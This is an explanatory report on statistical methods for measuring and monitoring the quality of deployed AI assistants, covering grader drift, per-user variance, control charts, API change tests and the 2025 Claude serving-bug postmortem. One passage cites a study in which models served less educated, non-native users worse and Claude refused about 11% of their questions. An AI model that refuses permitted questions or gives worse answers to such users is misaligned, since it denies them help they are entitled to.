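"Prediction-Powered Inference" (2023), which introduced the method of that name, estimates quantiles by making a separate correction at each threshold. Suppose the AI grader gives 2% of all answers a score of 40 or lower. In the sample that people also graded, the AI gives 2.5% of answers such a score and people give 5%. Adding that difference of 2.5 percentage points to the original 2% gives a corrected share of 4.5%, so the 5% quantile is slightly above 40. The evaluator repeats the calculation at 41, 42 and so on until the corrected share reaches 5%.

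With 200 human grades, only about ten answers fall in the worst 5%, so any estimate for that group will be imprecise. Stratified sampling helps here too. People can grade more of the answers that the AI grader scored low, along with a random sample of the rest, and the evaluator can then weight each group by its share of live use.

### When the grader changes

An AI grader may change during deployment, which changes the reported quality even if the system stays the same. If the grader's sensitivity falls from 95% to 92%, the pass rate in the example drops from 92% to about 89%. An evaluator who still uses the old sensitivity will conclude that true quality has fallen from 96% to 92%.

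*LLM Judges as Raters* reports that upgrading a grader to a newer version from the same family moved essay scores by up to 13% of the scale. The paper recommends keeping the same grader version, but this is only possible while the provider offers that version, and one became unavailable during the study.

A fixed reference set lets an evaluator tell a changed grader from a changed system. It consists of stored answers with human grades, which the current grader marks again at regular intervals. Since the answers and human grades stay the same, any shift in the marks beyond ordinary variation between runs must come from the grader. In the essay study, a set of 20 essays caught four of five shifts. Detecting smaller changes takes more examples, because a fall in sensitivity from 95% to 92% would mean only six more rejections among 200 good answers.

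Li mixed answers from a reference set into the stream of live ones and tested the method on two real changes to a grader. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, the method correctly identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. When the grader received stricter instructions, the method was correct in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second dataset. If the reference set and the live scores both signal a change at about the same time, the method always attributes the change to the grader, so it can miss a real fall in quality that happens then. To check for such a fall, the evaluator can measure the new grader's error rates and have that grader mark answers from before and after the change.

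Comparing only the grader's average score before and after an update can miss the most serious changes. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared older and newer versions of three open models as graders of machine-learning research proposals. The new version of Qwen was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new version of Mistral Small gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it still wrote a specific explanation for each. When the researchers used Mistral Small's scores to pick the top 30% of proposals, 59% of the selection changed between versions.

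One recommendation is to test a new version of the grader on about 200 grades before switching to it. If only the average score has changed, the evaluator can adjust the new scores. If the new version ranks answers differently, no adjustment can restore the old order, and the evaluator has to grade the old answers again with the new version. If the new version gives nearly every answer the same score, the owner shouldn't use it for that task.

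The reference set should come from the service's own requests. The new version of Mistral Small could still distinguish good code reviews from bad ones, so a test on code would have missed its failure on proposals. The new version of Gemma was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on a specially constructed set but only 0.11 on a broader one, where the difference could have been due to chance.

A reference set also becomes outdated as new kinds of requests appear. The owner can replace it a part at a time and have the same version of the grader mark both the old and new examples, so that the results remain comparable. After concept shift, people also have to revise the affected human grades.

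## Comparing quality across users and contexts

An evaluator can average graded answers over requests or over users. Suppose that an assistant fails on 1% of requests and that every user sends 100 requests a month. If each request independently has a 1% chance of failing, each user has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the failures are concentrated, the assistant might instead fail on every request from 1% of users and on none from the other 99%. The success rate over requests is 99% in both cases. The 2025 bugs in Anthropic's Claude models affected a larger share of users than of requests.

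The average over requests also gives the most weight to the people who use a service most. For example, an assistant might have 50 heavy users who send 1,000 requests each and 950 light users who send ten each. If it resolves 98% of the heavy users' requests and 80% of the light users', it resolves 95% of all requests but only 81% of the average user's.

Two further figures, the 5% quantile of users' average scores and worst-group quality, describe the badly served end of the distribution. Worst-group quality is the lowest average score among groups the evaluator defines, such as languages or customers' sites. Chance can distort both figures. For example, if every user has a true success rate of 95% and sends 20 requests, the 5% quantile of their observed scores is 85%.

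### How much a user's extra requests add

Requests from one user tend to succeed or fail together, because the user keeps the same language, documents and habits. The intraclass correlation, r, is the share of the total variance that lies between users. If each of them sends m requests, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be with independent requests by a factor called the design effect:

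1 + (m − 1)r.

The formula follows from the variance of one user's average, which is σ²r + σ²(1 − r)/m, where σ² is the variance of a single score. The first term is common to all the user's requests, so grading more of them doesn't reduce it.

If a sample has 10,000 requests, 20 from each of 500 users, and scores from the same user have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. The sample then estimates the average as precisely as 2,083 independent requests would. For a score of 95%, the standard error is 0.48 percentage points, instead of the 0.22 it would be if all 10,000 requests were independent.

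| Users | Requests from each | Requests graded | Equivalent independent requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 20 | 10,000 | 2,083 |
| 500 | 80 | 40,000 | 2,381 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 3,571 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Grading four times as many requests from the same 500 users adds only 14% to the information, and no number of requests from them can provide more information than 500/0.2 = 2,500 independent ones. Unequal use reduces the information further. If half of the 500 users send one request each and half send 39 each, the total is still 10,000, but m in the formula becomes Σm²/Σm, or about 38, and the sample provides only as much information as about 1,190 independent requests.

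An evaluator can avoid the formula by resampling whole users. The software draws 500 users at random with replacement, keeps all of each user's requests, recalculates the average and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these averages is the 95% confidence interval. *CrashGym* (2026), which tests AI agents in simulated market crashes, used this method in a study of 576 planned decisions in 24 simulated worlds, resampling the worlds rather than the individual decisions. *WorkWorlds* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated company, resampled whole tasks. It had only eight tasks, and intervals from so few clusters tend to be too narrow.

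### Separating users, tasks, contexts and runs

A mixed-effects model divides the variation in scores among its sources. In a simple version, each score is a sum:

score = overall average + user effect + task effect + context effect + remainder.

The user effect is the same for all of one user's requests, and the model treats it as a random draw from a distribution with a mean of zero. The variance of that distribution is the user variance component, and tasks and contexts have their own components. The model is "mixed" because it can also include fixed effects, such as the average difference between English and Portuguese.

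For pass-or-fail scores, the sum usually gives the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. A user effect of −1 then lowers the chance of success from 95% to 87% on an easy task and from 50% to 27% on a hard one.

The software estimates the user component from how much users' averages vary beyond what chance would produce. If all users had a 95% success rate, their averages over 20 requests would have a standard deviation of 4.9 points. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation is 10.7 points, because users' true success rates also vary, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points.

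To separate the effect of the user from the effect of the task, the evaluator needs data in which several users send each kind of task. If each user sends a different kind, a low score could come from either the user or the task. Live logs also contain each request only once, so they don't show how much quality varies between runs. The evaluator can estimate this variation by replaying a sample of requests several times on a copy of the system.

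An agent's scores can vary widely across repeated runs of the same task. On *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, differences between repeated trials of the same scenario accounted for 40% to 80% of the variance in scores given by AI graders. On all nine metrics, these differences were larger than the differences between scenarios. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) ran 432 combinations of task and configuration five times each and attributed about 54% of the variance to differences between repeated runs. One bad session is therefore weak evidence that an agent serves a particular user badly.

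### Users with few requests

A list of the worst-served users, ranked by raw score, will mostly contain people who sent one or two requests and were unlucky. Shrinkage corrects this by moving each user's score towards the overall average, and moving it further when there is less evidence:

estimate = overall average + w × (user's average − overall average), with w = mr / (1 + (m − 1)r).

With r at 0.2, the weight w is 0.2 for a user with one request, 0.83 for a user with 20 and 0.96 for a user with 100. Suppose the overall average is 95%, one user made only two requests and both failed, and another had 60 successes in 100 requests. Their raw scores are 0% and 60%, but the shrunken scores are 63% and 61%. The second user now ranks as slightly worse served, which is sensible because 40 failures in 100 requests are much stronger evidence of poor service than two failures in two.

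Shrunken scores vary less than users' true success rates, so a quantile calculated from them makes the lowest rates look higher than they are. It is better to take the quantile from the fitted distribution of true rates. If a beta distribution (a flexible curve for values between 0 and 1) describes the true rates of the users in the example, 5% of them have a rate below 74%, and that group averages 61%.

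Shrinkage can also hide a badly served minority. If a user who writes in Portuguese has two failed requests, their score moves most of the way towards an average that mainly reflects requests in English. If the statistical model includes language as a fixed effect, the score moves towards the Portuguese average instead.

### Generalizability theory

The weight w also measures reliability as the term is used in psychological testing, which is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences. To compare individual users with a reliability of 0.8, an evaluator needs 16 requests from each user if r is 0.2, and 196 if r is 0.02.

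Generalizability theory extends this calculation to several sources of error at once. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972, and *Generalizability Theory and Military Performance Measurements* (Shavelson, 1991) applied it to tests of military personnel. The evaluator first decides what to compare and which conditions the comparison should generalize to. A generalizability study then estimates the variance components from existing data, and a decision study uses them to predict the reliability of a planned test.

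Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, did this for nine agent benchmarks, with 29,923 runs from 54 models and 13 scaffolds. For ranking models, the reliability of a test with n_t tasks and n_s scaffolds is

V_model / (V_model + V_model×task/n_t + V_model×scaffold/n_s + V_rest/(n_t × n_s)).

Here V_model is the variance between models that persists across tasks and scaffolds. V_model×task reflects differences in which tasks each model does better on, and V_model×scaffold reflects differences in which scaffolds suit each model. Differences in difficulty that affect every model equally are not included, because they don't change the ranking.

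Take illustrative values of 1 for V_model, 2 for V_model×task, 1 for V_model×scaffold and 6 for V_rest.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 100 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 25 | 4 | 100 | 0.72 |

Doubling the number of scaffolds raises the reliability of model rankings more than adding any number of tasks. The real benchmarks showed the same pattern. Without more scaffolds, unlimited tasks would have raised reliability by at most 0.097, and on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web agents, only from 0.148 to 0.153.

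Rankings of complete systems, each a model with a particular scaffold, were far more reliable than rankings of models, at 0.935 to 0.994. The owner of a deployed service usually chooses between complete systems, so the low reliability of model rankings matters less. But Hardy and colleagues found absolute scores substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, and an owner who has promised to resolve 90% of requests needs a reliable absolute score.

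Variety of tasks also mattered more than quantity. Spreading the same number of tasks across all nine benchmarks, instead of drawing them from one, raised the predicted reliability of a general model ranking from about 0.44 to 0.75. Using about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a reliability of 0.71 and cost $8,144, whereas the full set cost over $47,000.

The data contained few repeated runs, so the analysis could not separate run-to-run noise from the way a particular model and scaffold interact on a task. It therefore does not recommend a number of repeats. With a fixed number of runs, more tasks are better than repeats for estimating an average, and *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) shows the same for equivalent versions of a coding problem.

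Estimates of variance components can be very uncertain when a study covers few models. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a reliability of 0.251 for a combined safety score, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. The interaction between models and benchmarks made up 58.8% of the random variance. The paper concludes that the data don't support using a single safety index in deployment decisions.

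### Small groups and chance extremes

The more groups an evaluator compares, the worse the lowest score will look. Suppose an assistant's true score is 95% for each of 100 groups, and people grade 50 answers per group. There is a 70% chance that at least one group's measured score will be 86% or lower.

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 555 business tasks, including 125 in customer support but only 18 in sales. One changed result therefore moves the support score by 0.8 percentage points and the sales score by 5.6. A Gemini model passed 480 tasks in each of two rounds, but 30 individual results changed between them. At that rate, about one sales result would change between rounds.

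One safeguard is to find the worst group in half of the data and measure its quality in the other half. Selection by chance affects only the first half, so the second gives a fair estimate. *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents* (2026) split its data this way to choose between agent workflows. In one study, it also widened its intervals from the usual 1.96 standard errors on each side to 2.46, because it reported ten intervals together. For 100 independent groups, the figure would be about 3.5. In another study, it ruled out one comparison because the effective sample size was 18.7, below a minimum of 20 set in advance.

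Combining categories makes the groups even smaller. With 12 languages, four levels of education, three types of device and five regions, there are 720 combinations, so 10,000 graded answers give an average of about 14 for each. Ignoring the combinations is risky, because a service may do tolerably well for non-native speakers and for people with little schooling but badly for people in both groups. A mixed-effects model is a compromise that estimates an effect for each category and a further effect for each combination, and shrinks the combination effects towards zero unless the data clearly support them.

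### Finding badly served groups without labels

Owners often don't know their users' education, dialect or disabilities, and may not be allowed to ask. They can still use the fitted distribution across users to put a lower bound on the average success rate of any sizeable group. In the example, the worst-served 5% of users have an average success rate of 61%, so any group containing at least 5% of users must average at least 61%, however the group is defined. If 61% is acceptable, the evaluator doesn't need to know who is in the group. However, the bound depends on the fitted distribution and doesn't apply to smaller groups.

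To look for groups of requests that fail unusually often, an evaluator can sort requests into clusters with similar wording and compare the clusters' failure rates. The evaluator can also train a simple decision tree to predict failures from recorded features, such as message length, attachments or the time of day. Either method may turn up a group that scored badly by chance, so the evaluator should grade a fresh sample from it. People can then read the failed requests to find out what their senders have in common.

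Having an AI model guess each user's group is less reliable. *DialectLLM* (2026) found that even strong models of 2025, such as Claude Opus 4.1, struggled to identify varieties of English. Wrong labels make differences between groups look smaller. If two groups of equal size have true success rates of 95% and 85% and the labels are right 80% of the time, the measured rates are 93% and 87%. Guessing sensitive traits may also be unlawful or unwelcome.

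### Measured differences between users

Much of the recent work on unequal service follows *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024), which tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B by putting short biographies of imaginary users before multiple-choice questions. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate when the user had little education or was not a native English speaker. Accuracy fell most when both applied. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated, non-native users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. Few people introduce themselves with such a biography, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their generated biographies may exaggerate the results.

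Such descriptions affect newer models much less. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) stored one line about the user in an assistant's memory and counted how often answers left out information that the user needed for a decision. According to the line, the user spoke English as a second language, had left school at 15, had a low income or had dyslexia. The largest increases in the omission rate were 8 percentage points for second-language speakers and 7 for people with dyslexia, both in a Gemini model. Most of the other effects were 5 points or less and could have been due to chance.

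Other contents of the memory had more effect. A long memory alone raised the Gemini model's rate of missing information from 16% to 40%, so an evaluator who tests only new accounts could overestimate the quality that long-standing users receive.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that stating a user's identity tended to make two small open models refuse more often, while writing the instruction in a dialect made them refuse less often. Testing with stated identities is therefore a poor substitute for testing with real users' wording.

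Dialect can also reduce accuracy. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) took questions that models had answered correctly in standard American English and reworded them in African American or Singaporean English. Accuracy was 7 to 20 points lower on a broad knowledge test and 5 to 16 points lower on yes-or-no questions. Part of those drops could be run-to-run variation, because some correct answers are lucky and a model would lose a few of them even if the wording stayed the same. Repeating the original questions would measure this effect. The models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemma 2B, were small and are now old.

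The differences between languages are larger and persist in newer models. *HealMed* (2026) compared medical accuracy in six widely used languages with accuracy in three less-resourced ones, Thai, Swahili and Zulu. Qwen3-32B, an open model, scored 21.7 points lower in the second group. In those three languages, the proprietary models scored 79% to 84%, while none of the open or specialised medical models averaged above 60%. *LoWAgent* (2026) found that agents that use websites also performed worse outside English, and that the drop was smaller for closed models, including GPT-6, than for open ones.

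For people with disabilities, the conditions of use can matter more than the accuracy of a component. Microsoft's *Assessing AI system performance* describes PeopleLens, smart glasses that tell blind children who is nearby. Its face-recognition algorithm was more than 90% accurate in earlier tests, but the whole system recognised only 10% of people in realistic data, where they didn't always face the camera. How much an error mattered also depended on the users. Children could often correct a missed identification by looking up, but hearing the name of someone who had already left confused them. Microsoft therefore separately tracked false identifications that lasted three frames or more.

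### Harder requests or a worse service

One group can score lower than another because it sends harder requests, even if the system handles each type of request equally well for both. For example, an assistant might resolve 97% of simple lookups and 80% of multi-step tasks for everyone in a company. If 80% of head office's requests are lookups and 70% of the warehouse's are multi-step tasks, their overall scores are 93.6% and 85.1%. The mix of requests explains the whole 8.5-point gap. If the assistant resolved only 75% of the warehouse's multi-step tasks, the gap would be 12 points, and the extra 3.5 would come from worse results on the same kind of work.

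An evaluator can make this division by comparing groups within each type of request, or by reweighting one group's results to match the other's mix of requests. Whether to adjust depends on why the requests are hard. If multi-step tasks would challenge any assistant, the adjusted gap fairly measures how evenly this one works. But if they are hard because nobody connected the assistant to the warehouse's stock database, the adjustment hides a fault that the owner could fix. *EnterpriseClawBench* (2026), built from real workplace sessions, found that agents' scores differed between job roles. It suggests that agents scored lower on some roles' tasks partly because those tasks are less common in public data, which would be a weakness of the models rather than a difficulty inherent in the work.

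Giving the system the same task in different forms separates the two explanations more directly. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) translated a set of agent tasks, and the simulated emails and calendars they rely on, into ten languages. It measured the share of tasks that each agent solved at least once in three attempts. All seven agents scored lower on the translated tasks than on the English ones, by 8.8 to 18.4 points.

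Even with matched tasks, the agents caused only part of the gap. Caciolai and colleagues attributed 55% of it to real agent failures, 35% to faulty translations and 10% to the automatic grader. If those shares applied to every agent, agent failures would account for about 5 to 10 points of the gap. A live service has no translated tasks, but its grader may be less accurate for some groups, so the evaluator needs human grades for each group.

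A small gap doesn't always mean good service. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest gap of the seven agents, but it solved fewer tasks than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, both in English and in the other languages. An owner who wants to raise worst-group quality should compare each agent's lowest group score rather than the gap.

Matching is harder when people differ in how they express themselves. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) used a model to translate real Chinese requests for writing help into English at different levels of fluency, then tested 34 open models on 5,000 of the translations. Each one-level improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-level scale, was associated with a rise of 0.04 to 0.14 points in answer quality, on a five-point scale. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a rise of 0.21 points.

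One of those aspects was content, meaning relevance and the development of ideas. A request with poorly developed ideas may give the model less information, in which case even a perfect assistant would give a worse answer. Among pairs of requests with similar meanings, those with better content, vocabulary and spelling still got better answers, but those with better grammar got slightly worse ones. Zhou and colleagues used an AI grader whose scores agreed only moderately with people's (a rank correlation of 0.55). The results are stronger evidence for a modest effect of overall fluency than for a ranking of its parts.

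Live data can also hide poor service because users adapt to it. People who get bad answers to difficult questions may start asking only easy ones, which raises their scores. Others leave. If half of a group's users have a 60% success rate and half have 90%, and each sends the same number of requests, the group's score is 75%. If two thirds of the users with the 60% rate leave, the score rises to 82.5% without any change in the assistant. The evaluator should follow everyone who started in the same month, including those who stopped, and report how many left from each group.

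## Detecting changes in quality after release

An owner who grades live answers every day will see the score move even if nothing has changed. A monitoring rule has to distinguish these chance movements from a real fall, and every rule trades false alarms against delay. If small dips set off the alarm, engineers will waste time investigating chance variation, but if only large dips do, users will put up with bad answers for longer.

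### How many graded answers a small fall requires

Suppose that an assistant resolves 95.0% of requests until a bug ruins a random 0.8% of them, which lowers its score to 94.2%. The simplest check is a planned test, in which the evaluator fixes the number of graded responses in advance and looks at the result once. To detect a fall from p₀ to p₁, the test needs about

n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

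responses. The 1.645 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. For a fall from 95.0% to 94.2%, n is about 4,800. For a fall to 92%, it is only about 380.

Grading 4,800 responses at 200 a day takes 24 days. This assumes the owner knows the old score exactly. If the old score comes from an equally large sample, each sample needs about 9,900 responses.

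Few owners would wait 24 days before looking at the results, but each extra look increases the chance of a false alarm. If the evaluator tests the accumulated results ten times at even intervals, using the 5% limit each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 17%. If the evaluator instead tests each day's responses separately, that chance reaches 79% within 30 days.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) uses simulated data to test a standard confidence bound that should be wrong 10% of the time. The bound's error rate stayed within 10% when it was checked once, at a sample size fixed beforehand, but soon exceeded 10% when it was checked continuously. Dividing the permitted error among all the checks brings the error rate back within the limit, but makes real drops in quality harder to detect because the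 correction ignores how much data successive checks share.

### Control charts and CUSUM

Walter Shewhart devised the control chart in the 1920s for factory production. To apply it to a deployed AI system, the evaluator plots each day's score and investigates any that falls outside a limit, usually three standard errors from the normal level. With 200 graded responses a day and a normal score of 95%, the standard error is 1.54 percentage points, so the lower limit is 90.4%. A score falls below that limit when there are at least 20 errors in a day, compared with the usual ten. If quality has not changed, this happens by chance about once in 375 days.

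The chart is good at catching large falls and poor at catching small ones, because it judges each day in isolation. CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, adds up the evidence from successive days. E. S. Page published it in 1954. If x_t is the number of errors on day t, the update is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k),

and the alarm goes off when S_t reaches a threshold, h. The allowance, k, usually lies halfway between the normal number of errors and the number after a fall that the owner wants to catch. To catch a fall from 95% to 93%, or from 10 errors a day to 14, k is 12. Setting h to 12 as well gives a false alarm about once in 430 days.

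| Day | Errors | Errors minus 12 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 14 | 2 | 10 |
| 7 | 17 | 5 | 15: alarm |

No day in this run reaches 20 errors, so the control chart doesn't signal a change. CUSUM also gives a rough date for the change, since the sum was last at zero on day 1. The owner can check the release log for changes around then.

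The average number of days until an alarm shows where CUSUM helps.

| True score | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 95% (no fall) | 375 | about 430 |
| 94.2% | 78 | about 30 |
| 93% | 14 | 6 |
| 85% | 1 | 1 |

An owner can run both rules on the same grades, but together they give more false alarms than either alone. Keeping more charts also produces more false alarms. If an owner keeps separate charts for 20 languages and each gives one false alarm a year, the owner will get one every two or three weeks on average.

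These figures also assume independent responses. If errors cluster by user so that the variance of the daily count doubles, the control chart will give a false alarm about every two months. Setting the limits from the day-to-day variation in past scores is safer. The evaluator also has to check that the grader hasn't changed.

### Anytime-valid tests

An anytime-valid test keeps its false-alarm limit however often the evaluator looks. One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that nothing is wrong. Suppose the claim is that the error rate is at most 5%, and the evaluator starts with an imaginary $1. Each error multiplies the balance by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6, and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.92/0.95 = 0.968. If the error rate really is 5%, the average multiplier is

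0.05 × 1.6 + 0.95 × 0.968 = 1,

so the bet is fair. The chance that a fair bet ever turns $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore check the balance after every response, raise an alarm if it reaches $20, and still have at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

If the error rate rises to 8%, the balance takes about 400 responses on average to reach $20, about as many as the planned test needs. But these stakes suit a rise to 8%. If the rate rises only to 5.8%, the balance tends to shrink and will probably never trigger an alarm. With stakes chosen for 5.8%, the balance would take about 4,800 responses on average to reach $20.

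Podkopaev and Ramdas use more general bounds that require no guess about the size of the fall and work for any score with a fixed minimum and maximum. They define risk as the average loss per case, which is the error rate if each error counts as 1. Their method has four steps.

1. Choose a tolerance, such as 5 percentage points, and the highest acceptable chance of ever giving a false alarm.
2. Use a graded sample from before release to calculate an upper bound on the original risk.
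3. After each new graded response or batch, calculate a lower bound on the average risk since release. The bound has to hold at every moment simultaneously.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The guarantee holds even if the requests keep changing during deployment, but it makes the test cautious. In one simulation, 1,000 earlier cases left a margin of about 2.5 points between the measured risk and its upper bound. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on the new risk had to be about 7.5 points above the old measurement to set off the alarm. A fall from 95.0% to 94.2% would never set it off, because the test was designed to ignore small falls.

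Averaging over the whole period since release causes a different kind of delay. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 100 days and then jumps to 10%, and the alarm requires an average above 7%. The average won't pass 7% until 67 days after the jump, however many responses the owner grades. The betting test has the same weakness, because its balance shrinks during the good period and then has to recover. The logarithm of the balance is a running sum, and CUSUM is essentially that sum with a floor at zero.

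Another solution is to start a new test every day and raise an alarm when any of the tests does. If each test has a 1 in 400 chance of ever giving a false alarm, the average time until a false alarm is at least 400 days. This guarantee is weaker than a 5% limit on the chance of ever having a false alarm, but it suits a service that will run for years. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, a 2023 paper on a related method, shows that the expected delay in detecting a rise in risk is shorter when the rise is larger.

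All these methods need graded answers. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces how many of them people must grade. It uses prediction-powered inference, which corrects many machine grades with a few human ones. As long as every round includes some true grades, the limit on false alarms holds however bad the machine grades are, and bad grades only delay the alarm.

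### Why a change in the inputs is weak evidence

Grades cost money, so many owners instead monitor the requests and raise an alarm when their length, language or topics change, though such changes can be harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a model to read handwritten digits and then fed it distorted ones, with an alarm set for a 10-point rise in errors. Of the three distortions they tried, only moving the digit within the image consistently raised errors that much, although it looks the least serious to a person. In a second test, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest consistently caused an alarm. A monitor that compared inputs could have raised an alarm in every case.

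Quality can also fall when the inputs stay the same, because of concept shift or a bug in the provider's serving software. An input monitor helps evaluators decide which requests to grade next, such as those in a language that has suddenly become common, but it can't replace grading.

### Testing a provider's model from outside

Many owners build their product on another company's model, which they reach through an API (an interface that lets software send requests). They can't see whether the provider has changed the model, but they can send it the same prompts at different times and compare the answers statistically.

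Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two sets of answers by counting the positions at which a pair of answers has the same token. The test statistic is

average matches within the old set + average matches within the new set − 2 × average matches between the sets.

If answers match at 12 positions on average within each set but at only 9 between them, the statistic is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To check whether this could be chance, the evaluator shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and counts how often the statistic is at least this large. With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected typical alterations, such as storing the model at lower precision, in a median of 77% of trials. In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues used the test to audit 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Eleven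 gave answers that differed from those of the model Meta had published.

Later methods need much less text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent only the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible first tokens. These probabilities fluctuate between identical requests, so the test compares averages over many requests. The researchers checked 189 endpoints (each a model at a particular provider) every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details.

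Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned token probabilities. Their method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* therefore uses only the answers. It relies on prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other even at temperature zero. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. If a prompt is still tied, three answers will agree by chance a quarter of the time, so they will agree on all of five tied prompts only about once in 1,000 checks. The method found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints in 23 days. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the provider had started sending requests for a Mistral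 model to a different model.

These tests work badly if the provider changes the model for only some requests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a fifth of the answers came from another model, the test of Gao and colleagues detected the substitution hardly more than 5% of the time, which is its false-alarm rate. It also found that different serving software can set off an alarm even if the model is the same.

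None of these tests measures quality, so a detected change may be an improvement, or too small for any user to notice. The sensible response to an alarm is to run a graded test on the owner's own tasks.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

An early debate about changing models concerned whether a change in a model's answers showed a loss of ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The best-known test was to determine whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

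Critics, including the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that the study confused changed behaviour with lost ability. The study's own data support this objection. Half of the numbers tested were prime, and the June version of GPT-4 called almost 99% of all the numbers composite, so it was bound to score about 50%. It would have scored nearly 100% on a test with only composite numbers.

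The prompt asked the models to reason step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, when its answers averaged 638 characters, but in June they averaged four. When Chen and colleagues left out the request for reasoning, accuracy fell only from 59.6% in March to 51.0% in June. Most of the 33-point fall therefore came from GPT-4 no longer reasoning step by step when asked.

The fall was still real for a company that relied on the old prompt. A new prompt may restore the old behaviour but not a lost ability, so the distinction matters when choosing a remedy. The two versions were separate, dated releases that customers could choose between, so the study is evidence about the effect of updates rather than of silent changes.

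### Claude's serving bugs in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three bugs in the company's serving software lowered the quality of some of Claude's answers in August and September 2025.

The first bug began on 5 August and at first sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. A user's later messages tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users had a long run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. The bug affected far fewer requests made through other companies' cloud services,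 with a peak of 0.18% on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

The second bug, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in an English answer. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic reversed the change.

The third bug came from new code for choosing tokens, which Anthropic's report dates to 25 August in one place and 26 August in another. The code removed a workaround that had been hiding a fault in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed the effect on Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after users' reports suggested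 the bug affected that model too.

Users started complaining in early August, but Anthropic found the complaints hard to distinguish from the usual ones and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. On 9 September, the company announced in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had fixed two bugs and was still investigating complaints about Opus 4.1. It published a full account of all three problems on 17 September.

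Anthropic gives several reasons why its own checks missed the problem. It relied too much on noisy evaluations, and Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The bugs also had different symptoms on different platforms, and nobody at first connected the rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's routine change.

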